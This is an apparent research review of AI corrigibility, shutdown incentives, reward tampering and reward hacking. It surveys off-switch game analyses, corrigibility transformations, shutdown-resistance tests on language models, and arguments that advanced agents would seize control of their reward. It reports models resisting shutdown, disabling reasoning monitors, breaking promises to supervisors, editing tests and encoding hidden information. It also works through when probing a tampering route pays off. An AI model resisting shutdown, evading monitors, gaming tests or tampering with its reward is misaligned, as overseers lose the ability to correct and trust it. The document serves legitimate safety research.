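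Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in its training situations. In a new situation, only a few of these functions favour shutdown, so the agent probably avoids it. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible, because trained agents generalize from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if it met only garden snakes in training.

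His last objection is that the proposed remedies make agents less useful. In a gridworld that Cullen and colleagues used, the agent has two steps to collect coins, unless it steps on a button that adds three more steps. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button and collect both coins. Agents trained to be neutral choose at random between the short and long games and collect as many coins as they can in either. Both kinds count as fully useful by the paper's measure, which compares each agent only with the best possible result for the same game length. But if the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 100, a neutral agent that chose each half the time would average 50.5 coins instead of 100. Better training would not recover the loss, because an agent that reliably chose the long game for its extra coins would have a preference between lengths.

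## Acceptance of shutdown with a safety margin

An agent that is exactly indifferent between running and shutting down loses nothing by interfering with its shutdown button. Other designs add a safety margin by making the agent strictly prefer to accept shutdown, or to wait for permission before acting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes one source of such a preference. A robot is considering an action without knowing how much a human would value it. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, she either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the action's value to her if it happens and 0 otherwise.

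Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p, which is above one half, and −1 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once earns 2p − 1 on average. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e, so waiting earns p − e. The robot's gain from waiting is therefore

(p − e) − (2p − 1) = 1 − p − e

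Since 1 − p is the probability that acting would be a mistake, the robot waits if it would be wrong more often than the human. At p = 0.9, it waits for any human who errs less than 10 percent of the time. If she errs 5 percent of the time, the margin is 0.05, and the robot still waits if its estimates of p and e are off by less than 0.05 in total.

A robot that is certain the action is good has no margin, because at p = 1 waiting loses e. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that such a robot is content to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is too uncertain waits so often that it is little use. The margin also shrinks as the robot learns. At p = 0.99, it waits only for a human who errs less than 1 percent of the time. Bypassing the human loses little value if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot bypasses her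 when it needs her.

When the robot is confident, most of the actions it proposes are good, so needless shutdowns reduce its payoff far more than missed ones at the same rate. At p = 0.9, waiting gains 0.05 if the human lets through half of the bad actions but never stops a good one. It loses 0.008 if she catches every bad action but stops 12 percent of the good ones. Any penalty for asking her is also subtracted from the margin.

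*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to a robot that uses a machine learning model to estimate a human's preferences from what she communicates. The robot never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A robot whose model outputs a single best guess acts as if it were certain, so it disables the switch when she is not fully rational.

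### A reward function with the wrong sign

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is. The agent's uncertainty about the reward provides a safety margin only if it allows for the mistake the designers made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples where it does not.

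In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so the risky action either earns 2 or loses 50. With probability 0.1, a sign error gives the agent the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from the risky action and takes it regardless of what the human recommends. In 5 percent of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 makes the average result negative whatever strategy the human follows. A shutdown button does not help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the agent, though still uncertain about θ, expects at least 2 from continuing.

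This sign error is large, since it changes the value of the risky action by 104 when θ is 1. An agent whose estimate was off by only a few points would still expect to lose nearly 50 in that case, and would shut down when asked. The incentive to shut down is therefore continuous in the reward error and has a wide margin, but the sign error exceeds that margin. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed. The margin depends on a roughly correct reward function, so it may be missing in those cases.

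Carey then tries several repairs. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown instructions, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action first, then ordering shutdown if the agent disobeys. But if the agent can reach its goal without passing through the state where the button works, the faulty agent takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes correct agents shut down too, so they do no useful work. Utility indifference does not help if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit. Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small verified module is correct.

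### When the human knows less than the agent

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human rational. In one example, an agent has code that deletes some files for a human. The code works on only one of two versions of her operating system. The agent can see which one, but only the human knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

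| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair earns 1.75 if the agent runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code. The margin therefore favors sometimes bypassing the human by 0.75, which is too much for a small correction to reverse.

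Garber and colleagues prove that if the human sees everything the agent sees, always waiting is among the best plans. If the agent sees everything she sees, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with three operating system versions, she at first knows only whether she has a version 1 or a version 2. Always waiting then earns 1, and the best plan that sometimes bypasses her earns 0.83. If she learns the full version number, always waiting earns 1.17, but running one type of code at once earns 1.33. The extra information changes the advantage of always waiting from +0.17 to −0.17.

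Letting the agent communicate can also make it less likely to wait. For any number of messages the agent can send, there are games in which adding one more message takes it from always waiting to waiting with probability arbitrarily close to zero. The best achievable payoff never falls when the players can say or see more, so a guarantee on payoff still holds after these changes, but a guarantee that the agent waits can fail. These results assume that there is a single decision and that consulting the human does not reduce the payoff.

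Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, approach the problem from the human's side and ask when she benefits from being able to shut an agent down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates their three conditions:

- The agent shuts down when she tells it to.
- She tells it to whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown.
- Shutting down at the start is worth at least 0 on average.

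Carey and Everitt call this combination shutdown instructability and prove that it guarantees she benefits on average. The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose all values lie between −B and B, and with probability m the agent goes ahead when she should have stopped it. Each such case is at most 2B worse than shutdown, so her average benefit is at least −2Bm. Needless shutdowns do not weaken this bound, although in the off-switch game they are the quickest way to remove the agent's reason to wait for her decision.

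### Five ranked terms

In the same paper, Nayebi gives an agent a reason to wait that depends neither on its uncertainty nor on the human's competence. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

- Deference is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or shuts itself off without it.
- Switch access is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that its off switch works unchanged, and falls as low as −1 otherwise.
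- Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact is 0 if the agent's behaviour leaves a set of side measures unchanged, such as whether the power supply is intact, and falls as low as −1 otherwise.
- Task reward lies between −B and B.

Let w1 to w5 be the weights. Suppose an agent that would act without approval waits instead. Deference rises by 2, which is worth 2 × w1. In the worst case, truthfulness falls by 2, low impact by 1 and task reward by 2B. The margin for waiting is therefore at least 2 × w1 − 2 × w3 − w4 − 2B × w5. The same comparison gives margins for telling the truth and for avoiding impact. The margin for avoiding impact depends on c, the size of the smallest nonzero impact.

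The table uses weights of 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, with B = 1 and c = 1. The total error is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the agent's estimate of the weighted sum. The probability of each failure is at most the total error divided by the margin.

| Failure | Margin | Bound at a total error of 0.001 | Bound at a total error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or shutting off without approval | 0.9 | 0.11% | 11% |
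| Lying | 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Avoidable impact | 0.1 | 1% | 100% |
| Any of these | | 1.3% | None |

Nayebi states the theorem for the last row, where the probability of failure is at most C times the total error and C is 1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.1, or about 13.1. The guarantee is continuous because this bound falls to zero as the error does. The narrowest margin, 0.1, contributes 10 of the 13.1. At a total error of 0.1, the combined bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, but the agent still acts without approval at most about 11 percent of the time.

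Widening the margins means giving the task less weight. Cutting the task's weight from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers C only from 13.1 to 8.3, and it makes differences in task reward easier for estimation error to hide. If the estimate of the weighted sum can be off by 0.005 in either direction, the agent can lose up to 0.01 of the sum by choosing the wrong way to do its task. That loss equals 0.2 of task reward at a weight of 0.05, and 1.0, or half of the whole range, at a weight of 0.01.

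The margin for impact is also sensitive to c. If the agent tracks ten side measures and can disturb only one, c is 0.1. With the original weights, the margin is then 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, and the task's weight has to fall below 0.01 to make it positive again. If impacts can be arbitrarily slight, no positive weight on the task is small enough. This is partly an artefact of the theorem, which treats even harmless impacts as failures.

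Nayebi's abstract describes the learned terms as accurate to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a bound on the uniform error.

Another drawback of the wide margin is that the agent waits whenever it can, however sure it is, so a person has to approve every action. Carey similarly objected that having an indifferent agent defer as a tie-breaker removes the point of giving the agent any autonomy.

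### Several decisions in a row

Nayebi's theorem for longer tasks needs much stronger assumptions. Waiting gains at least the margin in the current round, but it may change what happens in later rounds. If the weighted sum never exceeds M in absolute value, the discounted total from later rounds can differ by up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so the theorem requires every margin to be larger than this.

With the weights above, M is 2.15 and the smallest margin is 0.1, so γ must be below about 0.023. An agent with such a discount factor gives little weight to anything beyond its next decision. Whatever the weights, γ must be below 1/9, because the margin for impact is always smaller than w4, and M is larger than 4 × w4 since the three weights above w4 are larger still. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but this treats w4 as if it could rise without raising the other three weights. For larger discount factors,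 Nayebi suggests clipping rewards. Applying the same clipping in every round shrinks the margins along with M, so it cannot satisfy the condition when γ is one half or more.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because discounting shrinks the agent's loss from a failure in a late round. At γ = 0.02 and with the same weights, the three-round bound is informative only if the total error is below about 0.000005. Nayebi also bounds the gradual erosion of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, when none of the failures occurs. Over 100 rounds, the probability that the measure ever passes 0.5 is at most 99.9 percent.

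### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, accepts the short horizon and builds the future into the immediate reward. The method turns almost any goal into one that is corrigible, meaning that the agent has no incentive to avoid shutdown or other changes that people request through designated channels. It has three steps:

- The agent gets an option to refuse such requests at no cost, which it can combine with any action.
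- For each action, the agent receives as an immediate reward the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses.
- The agent receives a small bonus if it accepts requests, and its discount factor is set to 0, so only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose an agent is heading for a target worth 10. The direct path crosses a tile where a shutdown request arrives 90 percent of the time. A detour to a button that blocks requests lowers the value to 9. The table gives the agent's values with a bonus of 1.

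| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 1 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct path and refuses to shut down. If the designers remove the option to refuse, the agent takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct path and accepts shutdown.

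The bonus is the margin by which the agent prefers to accept a request. Errors in an action's predicted value don't change this margin, because both versions of the action use the same prediction. Designers can make the bonus as large as they like without affecting the task, because it is available with every action. In Nayebi's scheme, by contrast, a wider margin reduces the weight on the task.

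The bonus also leads the agent to accept shutdown if it learns a discount factor slightly above 0 instead of exactly 0. In Hudson's first experiment, the target is worth 32 and the bonus is 8, so the reward at any step is at most 40. An agent with a discount factor of 0.01 would value all its future steps at no more than about 0.4, far less than the bonus it gives up by refusing shutdown. Future rewards could outweigh the bonus only at a discount factor above about 0.17.

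Other ways to block a request have no such protection. The agent avoids the detour only because it lowers its return by 1, so its value estimates must be accurate to within 0.5. Hudson notes in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage interference that leaves the agent's return unchanged, and advises designers to make disrupting the channel reduce the return at least slightly. The agent must also predict that its refusals will work reliably. If it expects refusal to fail 1 percent of the time, blocking requests in advance raises its expected return by about 0.09, and it will take any detour that lowers its return by less than that.

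For agents that create other agents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating ones that are not corrigible. The penalty must exceed the whole range of the original values, and the designers must know in advance which actions create such agents.

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one of them the designated channel. Each tile sent a request 90 percent of the time, and each method was trained 64 times. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown through the designated channel in 89 percent of runs in one setting and 92 percent in another, about as often as requests arrived. Agents trained in four other ways, including with a large reward for shutting down, accepted in under 10 percent. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button that blocked the designated channel in 63 and 80 percent of runs. Carey predicted that agents with hard-coded obedience would get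 around the shutdown button in this way.

In a second test, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected this. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate was 1 percent. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The result is good evidence that the models follow this instruction, but much weaker evidence of how a model would act after training on the transformed reward.

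### Shutdown tests on language models

Other researchers have tested how models with no special training respond to shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish describe the best-known of these tests in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

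This first version did not tell the models to prefer shutdown to finishing the task. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

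Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They counted a run as compliant only if the model made the request that would shut it down immediately, without first exploring the file system. With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. A warning that a shutdown message might come, and that the model must then comply, raised this to 84 percent. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown came before the maths problems, and that the model should keep requesting problems, Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

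All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions and see little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. They do not claim that the clarified instructions would work in other environments, and in their setup, their clarified prompts worked better than those from the original research group.

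A critic in the comments replied that the models may still have reasoned that shutdown would get in the way of the task, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, the strength of that reasoning matters most, and designers cannot write an instruction against every harmful act that would help with some task. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a model that resists only because shutdown would interrupt its assigned task, and that this environment therefore provides little evidence of a more general tendency.

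Their disagreement is about the size of a margin, which a compliance rate measures only indirectly. If a model chose between complying and resisting like a softmax agent, the log-odds of complying would equal the advantage of complying divided by the temperature, plus a constant set by the base policy. The log-odds are −2.6 at a compliance rate of 7 percent and +1.7 at 84 percent, so the warning would have moved Gemini's advantage by about 4.2 times the temperature. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which puts the log-odds above 5.8 but gives no upper bound.

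To find the margin, a tester would have to keep the wording fixed and increase what the model loses by complying until it resists. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took one step in this direction by telling the models they would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. They still saw no resistance, but they did not raise the value of the unfinished task.

Thorstad adds that the task in Schlatter's test involved no significant harm and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. All the models named here date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The models may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

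## Incentives to manipulate people or tamper with rewards

An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone can still raise its score by influencing the process that rewards it or the people who instruct it. An agent tampers with its reward if it corrupts the process that produces the reward signal, for example by covering a sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the human feedback that trains this program. It compares the first kind to experiments in which scientists put an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain.

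Manipulation is harder to define. It typically involves deceiving people, threatening them, or withholding information to change what they believe or ask for. Under Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility, the agent must not attempt to manipulate its programmers, so the definition depends on intent. Carey and Everitt's conditions for human control concern behaviour instead, which is easier to test, but they allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could meet them if it cured cancer but also manipulated people into giving it more computing power, as long as people benefited overall.

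An agent has an incentive to influence something if doing so would help it achieve its objective. It may not act on the incentive, because the downsides outweigh the benefit or because training never led it to try. It can also influence people without an incentive to do so, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes just by showing them articles.

### Paths in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to rule out incentives to manipulate people or tamper with rewards using a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, and arrows for direct causal effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if being able to choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows.

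A causal diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same graphical criteria apply to an agent's intention to cause an outcome.

Suppose a recommender earns a reward for each click. Its posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the causal diagram allows an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions. Changing their opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the incentive disappears.

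The proof's main advantage is that it needs no numbers. No system compatible with the diagram has the incentive if the path is absent. If the path is present, some compatible systems have the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show which ones. A link of strength one in a billion therefore invalidates the proof, just as a strong one would. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strengths of incentives and that the designer has to know the causal links.

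If the link is weak, a guarantee still holds with a margin. Suppose the agent could gain at most G through X if the link had full strength, and the weak link passes on a fraction e of that gain. An optimal agent then influences X only if doing so loses it at most eG elsewhere. As with an error in the compensating term for shutdown, the incentive shrinks to zero with e, but the agent's choice can change abruptly.

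In the recommender, a link could survive because some users in the model's training data had already changed their opinions. Suppose a polarising post earns 0.1 fewer clicks than an ordinary one, but raises actual clicks by 0.1 on each of the next N posts. If the link has strength e, the agent gains 0.1eN later and loses 0.1 now, so it shows the post if e exceeds 1/N. The threshold is 0.1 percent for 1,000 later posts and 0.0001 percent for a million.

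### When it pays to test a way of tampering

An agent may also be unsure whether a link exists. Suppose honest work pays 0.8 per step for T steps and successful tampering pays 1 per step. The agent can spend one step on a harmless test, which pays 0 and shows whether tampering works. If the agent gives this a probability of p, working throughout earns 0.8T, and testing first earns on average

(T − 1)(0.8 + 0.2p)

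Testing loses 0.8 at the first step and gains an average of 0.2p at each later step, so it is worthwhile if

p > 4/(T − 1)

The threshold is about 4 percent at T = 100 and 0.04 percent at T = 10,000. An agent that gives tampering a probability of 0 never tests it, but for any positive probability, testing is worthwhile if the horizon is long enough. Because honest work earns 80 percent of the maximum, an epsilon-optimal agent with a large enough epsilon need not test, but it still may.

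Designers can raise the threshold by making tests lower the agent's expected reward. The table compares a harmless test, a test with a fixed penalty of 80 points, and a test with a 1 percent chance of ending all future reward, for example because people notice and shut the agent down.

| Steps T | Harmless test | Penalty of 80 | 1 percent chance of losing all future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | Never worthwhile | 8.1% |
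| 10,000 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 4.0% |

A fixed penalty only delays the problem, because the possible gain keeps growing with the horizon. The expected loss from a chance of losing everything grows along with the gain, so the threshold levels off at about 4 percent. If that chance is 20 percent or more, testing is never worthwhile.

Short horizons can also keep the agent from testing. With a discount factor γ and no final step, the threshold for testing is 4(1 − γ)/γ, which is 4 percent at γ = 0.99 and 44 percent at γ = 0.9. The threshold reaches 100 percent at γ = 0.8, so the agent never tests at that value or below.

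### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. In their main example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box, as its designers intend, or the number the camera sees. It could test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

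The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it will consider the camera. One objection is that trained systems may not think about reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing the reward process. But in tests designed to bring out explicit reasoning about graders, they found it in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts from two versions of OpenAI's o3.

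The argument also assumes that the agent plans ahead and rationally weighs the costs and benefits of learning. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward would never give up 0.8 in reward for information.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also assume that the agent has no strong built-in bias toward the intended hypothesis. The agent cannot learn this bias from ordinary experience, since both hypotheses predict the same rewards until something comes between the box and the camera. A designer might hope that the intended hypothesis is simpler and so starts with more weight. In the example above with T = 10,000, the odds in its favour would have to be about 2,500 to 1, which corresponds to a description about 11 bits shorter. With a billion steps, the description would have to be 28 bits shorter. These are modest requirements, but nobody knows how to measure such a bias in a trained network.

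Under either hypothesis, the agent must also lose little by testing. Monitoring and penalties can make the loss large, as the table shows, but only if the agent expects them. An agent that underestimates its chance of getting caught will test anyway.

The remaining premises are that the agent's possible actions include some way to gain control of the reward, and that an advanced agent usually beats less capable opponents when winning is possible. Designers may be able to make the first false by limiting what the agent can do, though an agent that only talks to people can still persuade them to act. They may be able to keep the second from applying by ensuring in advance that the agent cannot win. Neither measure affects the agent's incentive to test.

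Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that an agent in control of its reward would keep using more resources to protect it, including energy that people need. This assumes that the agent gives more weight to tiny increases in the probability of future reward than to the effort of obtaining them. They accept that most of their premises can be contested or avoided. Shorter horizons, imitation of people and quantilizers each avoid at least one.

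### How rarely a proxy reward is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing a proxy reward leads to poor results by the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If a proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of sets of rooms, so it is unhackable as long as the robot does not randomize which rooms it cleans.

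Even this proxy is hackable if policies can be randomized. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.9, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.8 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.9 to 0.8), but the owner values the second more (1.8 to 0.9).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one value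 and lowers the other. The result also holds for the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, since these also include every small variation on some policy.

An arbitrarily small change in the reward can therefore break unhackability, but the size of the resulting disagreements varies continuously. Suppose the proxy is within r of the true reward for every state and action. By the simulation lemma, any policy's value then differs by at most r/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. If the rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies' values is at most r/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. With r = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, out of a possible value of 100.

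Finite sets of policies are an exception because they always allow a non-trivial unhackable proxy, apart from one degenerate case that later authors excluded. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues any excellent policy, even one that training would never find, such as a policy that solves climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes.

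Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), consider the definition too restrictive. Their definition covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has less true value than the reference policy. A uniform error of r lowers the planner's true value by at most 2r/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example above. The proxy therefore cannot be hackable in this sense if the reference policy's true value is more than 0.2 below the best possible.

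*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to errors in the model of the environment. Except in trivial cases, any two models that rank policies differently also reverse the order of some pair, and here even finite sets of policies offer no general escape. The paper recovers a continuous guarantee by ignoring reversals of at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' transition probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation distance, no larger reversal can occur while the effective horizon is at most

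[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01, 101 for δ = 0.0001 and 1,001 for δ = 0.000001. A horizon 10 times as long requires a model about 100 times as accurate, as in the simulation lemma. The formula is tight, so a better proof could not extend the horizon.

### Objectives that ignore part of the world

Some designs keep the reward function but stop the agent from gaining reward through a particular causal path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" states, such as users' political views, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. The designer scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default behaviour, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing that state.

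In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent computes its rewards as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, since it still responds to changes it did not seek.

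Suppose the simulator leaves the path uncut in a fraction e of training episodes. The agent can push the person, try the short path, and take the long path if the short one is still blocked. Before any step penalties, this plan earns 10 in episodes where the path is uncut and 1 in the others, while taking the long path from the start always earns 1. If there is no step penalty, pushing increases the expected reward for any positive e. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, it does so only when e exceeds about 0.2 percent. A penalty of 0.1 per step raises this threshold to about 2 percent.

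Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. A rival method reassigned systems to different groups of users at each step but periodically returned them to the same group, which weakens the incentive without removing it. It seemed to work early on but eventually produced more drift because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

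Even random recommendations caused some drift, so removing the incentive did not make the system safe. The method protects people only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to cause harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. The designer also needs a correct causal graph and a way to simulate the default behaviour.

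### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer in advance. They prove that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

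They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and poor code. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on good tests that it never saw.
- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. A model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.
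- A gridworld agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA, it did not.

A small leak of future reward into the training objective matters only if the first step of the hack gives up little immediate reward. In the tampering example, an agent that is certain tampering works loses 0.8 now by running the test, so it runs the test only if its discount factor exceeds 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.01, it would give up at most about 0.002 to run the test, but it would still run one that lost no reward. In the camera gridworld, lengthening the planning horizon made the hack more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, which left a narrower range of horizons at which it did the job without hacking.

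Outcomes can also affect the reward through the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. Approval must therefore depend on whether a plan seems good beforehand, not on how it turns out.

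MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. It also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for future systems whose results people can no longer evaluate reliably, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A causal diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is in a trained model. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure that strength by changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy gets documents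 with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the other authority's.

The documents give the two authorities opposing preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because models may recognize a test there. To check the method, they trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

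They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, on average over 14 evaluations. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The model's choices changed little in conflicts between the other authorities.

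Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If the model chose like a softmax agent, the change in belief would have moved the late checkpoint's preference by about 4.2 times the temperature, nearly six times as much as the early checkpoint's. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Each experiment gives the model one belief or its opposite, so the results do not show whether a model that is 1 percent sure the grader rewards deception would deceive slightly more often or not at all.

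Training two models to cheat also made them follow the grader's preferences more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style question, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

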